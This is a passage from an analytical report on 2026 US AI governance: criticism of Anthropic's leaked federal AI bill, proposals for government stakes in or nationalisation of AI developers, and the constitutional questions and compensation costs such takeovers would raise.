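| Who tests | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government or licensed outsiders |
| State safety laws | Largely overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

Advocates of stricter regulation objected most. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, though better on developers' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Opposition from this group is informative because its members would normally welcome more AI regulation. In the invented figures above, a measure endorsed by a sponsor but not by a disinterested expert had only a 24% chance of being good.

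Their objections were mostly about verification and the power to block. The evaluators would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for auditors or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

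When deciding whether to suspend a model, the court would have to consider the harm that suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, so it would probably have failed the test unless a judge accepted that something far worse was about to happen.

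Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the high bar by arguing that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He said the thresholds came from existing Californian law, and that the government would keep its other powers, including export controls. He also compared the procedure to emergency orders over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace safety officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that an AI disaster may be impossible to reverse. A regulator that can stop a model before arguing its case will sometimes stop a harmless one. With a 45-day limit, that mistake would be expensive but temporary, which favours Mowshowitz's position.

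The preemption clause is the hardest part to defend as safety. In June Anthropic had told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Hashim writes that the draft would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft probably made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

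Replacing several state laws with one federal law saves developers money, but it makes nobody safer unless the federal law is stronger. Cimino defended replacing them partly on the ground that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law that leaves the states free to add to it. Such a trade can be worthwhile if the federal law is strong enough. LawAI thought GAAIA, the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, was the best attempt so far, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call (2026), and a time limit would at least make Congress reconsider the question.

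The tax test works better on individual clauses than on the whole bill. If Anthropic couldn't profit from the law, it would still have reason to want stronger security at every developer, because a stolen model endangers everyone. It would have much less reason to want protection from state courts.

After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Six weeks later, Amodei's principles addressed most of the critics' complaints. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

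That may well be true, and it would make the draft weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity but better evidence about who should write the law. A company whose chief executive wanted strict rules still produced a draft that protected the company, perhaps without anyone intending it. The public learned of the problem only because somebody leaked the text. Nobody can yet check the November principles in the same way, because Anthropic has not published a bill that turns them into legal text.

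### When the sponsor's gain is itself a danger

Besides treating the sponsor's profit as a reason to doubt its word, critics can count the source of that profit as part of the harm. In the example of the testing rule, the leading developer gained because three rivals closed. Those closures would also leave one company in control of a technology that might be powerful enough to overwhelm a government. Its customers could not switch to a competitor if it became careless, and no rival laboratory would be working at the same level to notice its mistakes. On this view, any judgment of whether a measure is safe has to include its effect on competition.

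Some people think Anthropic's plans already depend on such a concentration of power. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control. According to the essay, Anthropic would then use its lead to do alignment research and finally gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step meant to settle who can build dangerous AI. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. A safety rule that widened the lead would give the company more time for alignment research, but also more power over everyone else.

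Whether a rule is worth having could depend on the size of the effect. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The annual chance that at least one does is about 3.9%. If a rule closes three of them, the chance falls to 1%, a reduction of 2.9 percentage points. But if the survivor's unchecked power adds more than 2.9 points of danger, through misuse or carelessness, the rule has made the world less safe. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company that expects to be the survivor is likely to underestimate the danger its own power would add.

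Defenders of regulation can accept all of this and still deny that a profitable measure is a bad one. The danger comes from rivals closing, and a sponsor can profit without that happening. Embedded evaluators might raise Anthropic's sales by reassuring hospitals and banks, while every rival stayed in business. Legislators can also design rules to keep competitors alive, by exempting companies far from the frontier or by charging for tests in proportion to revenue. An unregulated race may not preserve competition either, because recursive self-improvement could widen a small lead until nobody else can catch up, and a compulsory wait would slow that process.

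This reply works well for testing, evaluators and the wait. It is much weaker for a cap that locks in the developers' current ranking, or for an antitrust exemption that lets the largest companies agree on how often to train. Those measures inherently reduce competition, so their supporters would have to show that the added safety outweighs that loss.

Governments can concentrate power too. An agency able to stop any training run could use that power to punish a company it disliked, and a court has already found that the Department of War retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. The high bar in the leaked draft would have protected developers from such abuse, but it would also have left the public more exposed to a dangerous model. Legislators have to decide which danger is worse, and a company that the government has recently punished is badly placed to make that decision for them.

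## What forms of government takeover have been proposed?

In July 2026 the US government owned no shares in OpenAI, but its officials could influence what the company sold. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" in talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman was also offering the government 5% of the company, which might have added little to the power officials already had.

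A government can therefore have ownership without control, or the reverse, and the proposals for a takeover vary widely in how much of each they include. The table lists them roughly from the least of both to the most.

| Form of takeover | What the state would get | What investors would keep | Main aim | Progress by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft nationalisation | Influence over releases, customers and uses | All their shares | National security | Already happening |
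| Minority stake | About 5% | About 95% | Sharing wealth | Early talks |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | Nearly all the profits | Regulation and national security | An academic's suggestion |
| Tax paid in shares | 50%, with votes and board seats | About half the value of their holdings | Sharing wealth, with some public control | A bill before the Senate |
| Takeover after a collapse | Whole companies | Probably very little | AI as a public service | A newspaper essay |
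| Seizure | Whole companies | Nothing | Safety and democratic control | A magazine column |
| Single state project | Command of frontier training | Depends on the design | National security | A recommendation to Congress |

### Control through contracts and orders

Soft nationalisation is a growth in government control through contracts, orders and rules, without a change of ownership. Analysts use the term mainly to forecast that officials worried about national security will acquire such powers one at a time, and will buy or seize a company only if these measures fail. Under soft nationalisation, shareholders keep their shares, though a government order can reduce the shares' value.

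Contracts give the government fairly weak leverage over AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. By May 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at nearly $47 billion a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, so it could afford to lose a contract worth less than half of 1% of its yearly revenue.

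The Pentagon tried something stronger in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Congress passed that act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It gives the president several powers that could reach an AI developer:

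- **Priority orders.** The president can make a company accept a contract for national defence and serve it before other customers.
- **Investment.** The government can pay companies to expand production, and in 2025 the Pentagon used this power to buy a large stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials.
- **Demands for information.** In October 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
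- **Agreements between competitors.** The government can sponsor these and give the companies a defence against antitrust suits.

None of these powers lets the government take a company's shares against its will. The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

It isn't clear that a priority order would have worked on Anthropic either. Rozenshtein thinks it depends on exactly what the government demands. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have said that its two restrictions were regular terms, and that it does not supply a model retrained without safeguards. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same Claude as everyone else, with a clause removed from the contract. No court had to decide, because the government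 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

Whether developers can lawfully slow down together is disputed. In principle, a government that wanted a joint slowdown could use its power under the act to sponsor an agreement for one. But Congress wrote this part of the act to expand supply in an emergency, and an agreement to train fewer models would reduce it.

Export controls have had more effect than the Defense Production Act so far, since they took two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit advanced models to the government for 30 days before release, but did not require it. Export controls may also explain why developers complied, because companies will be more willing to cooperate with officials who can force another company to withdraw its models. OpenAI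 held back the full release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards.

A review of this kind improves safety if officials find a dangerous capability and the developer fixes it. Altman did not describe OpenAI's changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the model safer. Officials can use the underlying powers for different purposes. Biden used the Defense Production Act to learn about safety tests, while Hegseth threatened to use it to remove limits that Anthropic regarded as safeguards.

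### A small public stake

Altman first suggested a public stake in AI companies to Trump early in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI included a "Public Wealth Fund" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, its list of proposals for spreading the benefits of AI. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and citizens would share the returns.

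Trump publicly adopted the idea on 5 June, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that stakes in AI companies would make the American public a partner and "make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). He added that people would like AI better as a result, which probably also explains some of the industry's interest. Industry supporters had discussed giving up stakes of between 1% and 5%.

The Financial Times reported a more specific version at the start of July. OpenAI had suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend (as relayed in Outlook Business, *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*). Existing investors would keep the other 95%.

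A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web (2026). That is roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at its share price in early December, would raise the annual payment to about $18. The two companies would have to grow more than fiftyfold in value for the payment to reach $1,000.

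Nothing in the reported plan would make a model safer. The shares might come with votes, but 5% would rarely be enough to decide anything. The government would also gain a financial interest in the releases it was reviewing. Several investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

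In July a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, and they appear to have produced no agreement by December. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government obtained its 9.9% stake in Intel under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip makers, and no similar law covers AI developers.

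Developers could instead sell shares to the government, as Intel did. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes this option. Investors would then own a smaller part of a company with more cash, so they might lose nothing. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that the administration already holds interests in about 20 private companies.

### A veto without the profits

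Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks control matters more than revenue. He proposes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the government hold a golden share in each leading developer. A golden share, however small a stake it represents, gives its holder special rights, usually a veto over certain decisions. Britain kept golden shares in some of the utilities it privatised. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and can use it to stop production from moving abroad.

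Investors would keep nearly all the profits, though the shares might fall if buyers feared the veto. The effect on safety would depend on which decisions the government could veto, and Avi-Yonah does not list them. A veto over new training runs or releases would resemble the blocking power in Amodei's five principles, except that it would operate inside the company. The government could use it to stop a dangerous model but not to make a reluctant company do safety research.

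Avi-Yonah gives both safety and national security reasons. He argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most intellectual work, could do massive damage. He also notes that the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies in May 2026, and he considers AI at least as great a security risk as quantum computing. If a golden share proves too weak, he would consider treating developers as public utilities, an approach that once subjected American companies to price controls and continuous supervision. No legislator appears to have taken up either idea for AI.

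### Half of every company

The most detailed plan for public ownership came from tax scholarship. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. They argued that the public deserved a share of the result because developers had built their models partly from copyrighted work used without permission. Part-ownership would also give the public some influence over harms such as discrimination by AI systems.

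Paying in shares takes no cash from the company and costs the government nothing. The Treasury does not need to know what the shares are worth, which helps with a company like OpenAI, whose shares have no market price. Avi-Yonah traces a similar idea to the economist Dean Baker, who suggested replacing the 21% corporate income tax with a 21% government stake in each company.

Bearer-Friend told The Financial Express that the approach would not give the government a controlling stake. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill had taken up their framework, but Sanders set the tax much higher, at 50%.

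The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. Anthropic would have to create about 13.1 billion shares, doubling its total. Existing investors would keep all their shares, but the business would be worth roughly the same with twice as many shares, so a holding worth $12,000 would fall to about $6,000. Whenever an employee exercised an option, the company would have to issue a matching share to the public fund to keep its stake at half.

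The tax would reach well beyond frontier developers, to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI were together worth only about $0.9 trillion at their valuations that spring, so most of the fund would come from other businesses, such as chip makers and the AI divisions of large technology companies.

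Those divisions would have to become separate companies within 90 days, so Google would lose DeepMind. Read literally, the bill would also stop Amazon and Google from owning any of Anthropic, because an AI company could not be "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. That would remove many of the overlapping interests among developers, their suppliers and their rivals, though 90 days is very little time to do it.

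An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose directors to represent the fund. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

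With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass its own if every other shareholder opposed it. Many small shareholders never vote, so at most listed companies the commission would usually win. The outcome at Anthropic is less clear. The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including those that give the founders and the company's trust their special powers, and the bill does not specify who would prevail if the commission disagreed with them.

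Sharing wealth is the bill's clearest purpose. Sanders's office expects an annual payout of 5%, or $350 billion, to provide more than $1,000 for every American, which is about right for a population of 340 million. The source of that money is less clear. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares and gradually lose its stake. For the government to keep its shares, the companies would need to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, because private investors would hold the other half and be due the same amount.

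Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", and the commission must pursue five goals: public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could vote to delay a model even if the delay cost investors money, and nobody could sue them for putting safety first, which is stronger protection than directors have at an ordinary company.

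The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves one seat for someone with AI safety expertise, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former sales executive could probably qualify.

A more serious weakness is a clause against coordination. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. If it delayed new models at both Anthropic and OpenAI for three months, opponents could argue that it had broken this rule. But if it delayed only Anthropic's, customers could move to OpenAI. The commission might therefore be unable to slow the leading American developers down together, even though it would own half of each. Congress could fix this by adding a narrow exception for safety to Sanders's bill.

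The U.S. Senate recorded the bill as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it appears to have received no vote by December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

The idea has some support on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed smaller stakes as "tip money" and told NOTUS that companies should give up half their equity to American citizens. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observed that Trump and Sanders have a similar instinct about sharing the gains. Trump, however, was discussing voluntary stakes.

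### Buying or inheriting a failed developer

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in *The Guardian* in August 2026 that the US should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lost faith in them (Schneier and Sanders, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). They thought this might happen because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. They wrote that the public would still want the products even if nobody could make money from them.

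The state would divide each company in two. Its research staff would join something like a national laboratory under the supervision of Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion a year in research spending. The company's computing would become a utility with regulated prices, perhaps under local or regional ownership. Schneier and Nathan Sanders oppose a "golden parachute" for executives or investors, and shareholders would by then own very little of value. They would also move the best-paid researchers towards civil-service salaries.

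The plan is mostly about public service, but some of its steps could improve safety. A public owner would not need to run rival training programmes to impress investors, and could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. The two companies would also stop trying to replace people with artificial general intelligence, a goal that Schneier and Nathan Sanders call "fanciful and anti-social". This would be a large change to their research, but the US government could reverse it if it decided it needed such AI for defence.

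In June, before this essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) set out doubts about the senator's bill. It favoured energy taxes on AI companies and publicly run AI instead. It suggested that companies willing to give up stock expected government favours worth more in return.

By December, the condition for their proposed takeover looked less likely to be met. Anthropic's shares were trading well above the offer price, and OpenAI was struggling to raise money but had not collapsed. The government could also meet the condition without wanting to, if it rescued a failing developer in a hurry, with no plan for running it.

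### Seizure without payment

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for Zeteo on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction and said its present owners could not keep it. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied three days later in a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners "should get nothing", or, as the subheading put it, "$20 and bus fare".

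Ackerman's safety argument for seizure is mainly about who makes the decisions. He thinks the executives are untrustworthy and the researchers are reckless to keep building something they believe could kill everyone. The public cannot see inside the companies to check whether the danger is real. Seizure would remove the owners' financial reason to continue, but it would make the models safer only if the officials who replaced them were more careful or stopped training.

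He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would be an odd remedy for that unless Congress kept the military away from the models, because it would give the same state outright ownership of them.

Ackerman's opening evidence is weaker than it looks because he treats the 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's leaked bill as permission for smaller disasters. The threshold only governed when a court could suspend a model, and would not have made it lawful to harm fewer people.

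Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the "lever of victory". Because the act cannot transfer shares to the state, his plan would need a new law, and the Constitution's rules on paying for property would still apply. But jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government will change the rules if the stakes are high enough. The engineer thinks the practical side is harder, because an AI laboratory is much more fragile than the steel foundries the act has traditionally dealt with.

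Full nationalisation was still only being debated as of December. Altman said early in 2026 that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. But Lichtenberg quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, as saying in June that he had spent six months warning other technology executives that the government would nationalise their companies.

### One national project

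A government could also combine the leading developers' work in a single programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, with several hundred of the best researchers working at a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought the companies might join a government project through a joint venture or contracts, much as Lockheed Martin builds aircraft for the Pentagon, without the state needing to buy them. Investors could then keep their shares and collect fees, while officials decided what to train and who could use it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked partly this way. The government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran them for its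 costs plus a fee of one dollar.

His two main safety arguments were that only a government could protect the models from foreign spies, and that a country with a secure lead could give up part of that lead to work on alignment. A single project would also end the race among American developers, because one director would set the pace for all of them. The race with China would continue and might speed up.

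In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence quickly. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would keep their owners, but the government would sign long-term contracts with them and give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

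Researchers who examined the idea in 2025 mostly worried about how other countries would respond. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence would be as decisive as its supporters believe, a race to build it would invite war, raise the risk of losing control of the AI and threaten democracy at home. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected China to sabotage an American project before it succeeded, partly because nobody can hide data centres as large as the project would need. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explored an international version in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, in which a group of countries would jointly own the project, as countries once did with the satellite network Intelsat.

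Congress had not created a unified AI project by December 2026. The nearest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for AI research, with companies as partners, but AI developers keep their existing owners and managers.

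## Would a takeover pay the investors?

If Congress bought a healthy AI developer, investors would probably receive at least the market value of their shares. If it took half the shares as a tax, or rescued a company that was about to fail, they might receive nothing. For a company the size of Anthropic, the difference could be $1 trillion or more, so investors have good reason to care how a takeover happens as well as whether it does.

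### What the Constitution requires

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation." Shares are property, so a law that transferred them to the Treasury would oblige the government to pay for them. Spencer Ackerman's plan to give the owners nothing would fail unless the courts found an exception. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. The usual example is pulling down a house to stop a fire. That exception might justify shutting down a dangerous model, but it is a weak justification for keeping a profitable company and running it.

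The "public use" requirement is easy to meet. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a redevelopment because the city expected new jobs and tax revenue. Preventing an AI disaster is a more obvious public purpose. The government's legal case would be weaker if it took shares from today's investors and resold them to others. RSM's *Supreme Court, Steve Jobs and the Billionaire Income Tax* interprets *Kelo* as suggesting that extra tax revenue alone might not justify a forced sale.

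Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They do not increase it when the owner did not want to sell or when the government badly needs the property. For Anthropic they could start from the share price. For OpenAI they would have to choose between valuations such as $852 billion and $1.25 trillion, which put half the company at $426 billion or $625 billion.

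The government pays far less often when it only restricts what owners may do. According to Musser, a regulation is automatically a taking if it destroys all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations, and how closely it resembled an ordinary seizure. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard without payment, although the owner said the land's value fell from $800,000 to $60,000. The government would probably not have to compensate investors for a safety rule that cut a developer's value by 30%.

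In December 2025 xAI invoked the Takings Clause in a suit to block a Californian law that makes companies publish information about their training data, arguing that publication would take its trade secrets. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secrets. But the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and developers rely on trade secrecy to protect their models. The government would therefore still owe compensation if it seized the models and left investors with the shares.

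### Why a president would need Congress

A president acting alone would face a further limit, even if the government offered full payment. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Shareholders kept their shares, and the companies' managers kept running the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress granted it. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power of this kind in 1947.

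Justice William Douglas supported the ruling by arguing that the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can provide the money, so only Congress can authorise a seizure. That reasoning applies with some force to AI developers, because compensation for half of a $2 trillion company would be roughly a seventh of annual federal spending.

Presidents can still accept shares that companies agree to hand over. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, object that the Trump administration has made such deals without clear government-wide authority from Congress. They also doubt that a company bargains freely with officials who control its federal contracts and regulatory approvals. A board under such pressure might give up shares for less than they are worth, and its investors would then struggle to claim compensation because the company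 had agreed to the deal.

### What a $2 trillion company would cost

ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued Anthropic at nearly $2.2 trillion on a fully diluted basis on 3 December 2026, when its shares were at $122.14. So $2 trillion is a reasonable round number for an example.

| Terms of the purchase | Government pays | Investors' gain or loss on the shares they sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
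| Half, at the market price | $1 trillion | None |
| All, at a 25% premium | $2.5 trillion | +$500 billion |
| Half, after a threat of regulation cuts the price by 30% | $700 billion | −$300 billion |
| All, at a 25% premium, after the same fall | $1.75 trillion | −$250 billion |

Private buyers of listed companies usually pay a premium because shareholders can refuse to sell. The Constitution does not require the government to pay one, so the 25% premium would have to come from negotiation or from a decision by Congress to pay more than required. The table also assumes that the government buys existing shares. If it bought new shares from the company at the same price, a half stake would cost $2 trillion, though the company would then hold the cash.

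The valuation date can matter more than the premium. Anthropic's shares closed at about $83 on 25 November and about $120 on 3 December. Buying half of the outstanding shares would have cost the government about $240 billion more on the later date. If Congress set the price at the 25 November close, someone who had bought at $120 would lose nearly a third of their money.

Courts try to stop either side from profiting from the takeover's effect on the price. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to pay landowners for a rise in value that a public project had caused. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), it held that the government could not pay less because the prospect of the taking had lowered the value. So if the 30% fall in the table came from fear of a takeover, investors should still get $1 trillion for half. If the fall came from a safety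 rule that Congress would have passed anyway, the correct price would be $700 billion.

Nobody could easily tell which of these had happened. A fall during talk of both regulation and nationalisation would be at least as hard to explain as Anthropic's rise on 30 November.

Congress could set the valuation date in the law, as Parliament did when it nationalised Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. The government valued the companies as if their shares had traded on the stock exchange in the six months before the February 1974 election, when Labour campaigned on a promise to nationalise shipbuilding. This removed the threat's effect on the valuation, but it also ignored three years of inflation and growth. The former owners complained that they had received a fraction of what the companies were worth, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld the terms in *Lithgow v. United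 Kingdom* (1986). An American court would be less likely to accept such terms, because the Fifth Amendment normally requires the full market value at the time of the taking.

Investors who expect a generous price could come to want a takeover. Suppose they see a 40% chance that Congress will buy the whole $2 trillion company at a 25% premium, and expect no change in its value otherwise. The shares should rise until the company is worth $2.2 trillion. If Congress then paid a 25% premium on the new price, it would pay $2.75 trillion instead of $2.5 trillion. Under the rule in *Miller*, a court could not award the extra $250 billion, but Congress could still choose to pay it.

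Even a price with no premium could appeal to investors if the alternative were strict regulation. If a rule reduced the company's value from $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion, they would lose $600 billion without compensation. If Congress instead bought the company for what it was worth before anyone proposed the rule, they would lose nothing. They would therefore have a financial reason to agree that AI is too dangerous for private companies to own.

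### Is Sanders's share tax a tax or a taking?

If Senator Bernie Sanders's bill applied to a $2 trillion company, investors would lose about $1 trillion and receive nothing in return. That loss would stand if the courts accepted the measure as a tax, but if they ruled it a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares or abandon the plan.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders' plan would plainly be a taking, even if the government took only half of a property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of a roof. Somin also stresses control, because the right to decide how property is used is a large part of owning it, and Sanders openly wants that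 right for the public. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, officials could take a house without compensating the owner by calling it a tax payable in land.

Somin wrote this before Sanders published the bill, so it does not address newly issued shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who designed the tax that Sanders adapted, rely heavily on that feature. They argue that issuing new shares does not confiscate the old ones but "simply dilutes their value." They add that the taxing power has always let the government claim property without paying for it, so long as it uses the proceeds for the general welfare. The tax need not be paid in cash. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they cite *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

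The oyster case offers some support, but not much. Maryland asked packers for a tenth of their empty shells or the equivalent in money, and shells, unlike shares, carry no votes. The point about dilution is also more formal than economic, because an investor who keeps every share but loses half their value and half their voting power has lost about as much as one who had to surrender half the shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that the bill would override the company bylaws and shareholder votes that normally govern the issue of new stock.

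Drawing on the legal scholar Eric Kades, Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that some judges have treated a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. Listed shares are close to money because anyone can sell them in seconds, but no court has decided whether they are close enough. OpenAI's unlisted shares would be a harder case. They think the largest open question is whether Congress can set a tax as a number of shares instead of a sum in dollars. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a county could not keep the surplus after it sold a woman's home for far more than she owed in tax. Sanders's bill would create no dollar debt to compare with the value of the shares.

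Glogower (2024) lists signs that a payment is really a taking, such as falling on a particular person instead of a broad group, concerning a particular piece of property, or serving a particular purpose instead of the general welfare. Sanders's tax would reach many companies and fund payments to the whole population. But it would apply to one industry and require one kind of property, which the government would use to control the companies. Because of that control, Somin's side has the stronger argument about a 50% stake. A small stake with no votes would look much more like a tax.

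The bill could also fail as a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax, such as one on property, among the states by population. A Washington Times (2026) opinion piece on a proposed wealth tax explains that each state's share of the revenue must match its share of the national population. Vermont, Sanders's state, has about 0.2% of the country's people, so if his tax raised the $7 trillion he expects, AI companies there would have to supply about $13 billion, which is absurd.

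Reuven Avi-Yonah, who wants the government to control the leading AI developers, offers Sanders little support here. In a column excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Avi-Yonah* (2026), he concludes that wealth taxes are unconstitutional because they are unapportioned direct taxes. His essay on AI developers does not address whether the share tax is one. Brooks and Gamage (2020) argue in *Why a Wealth Tax Is Definitely Constitutional* that wealth taxes are constitutional, and the Supreme Court expressly left the question open in *Moore v. United States* (2024).

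Sanders tried to avoid the problem by drafting an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress need not apportion. The Senate text describes the activity as "systemically important AI activity." Bearer-Friend and Polcz think their own tax could qualify as an excise, but concede that its economic effect would probably resemble that of a property tax. Congress could avoid most of this litigation by taxing AI companies' profits in cash and buying shares with the money, though acquiring half the shares this way would take many years.

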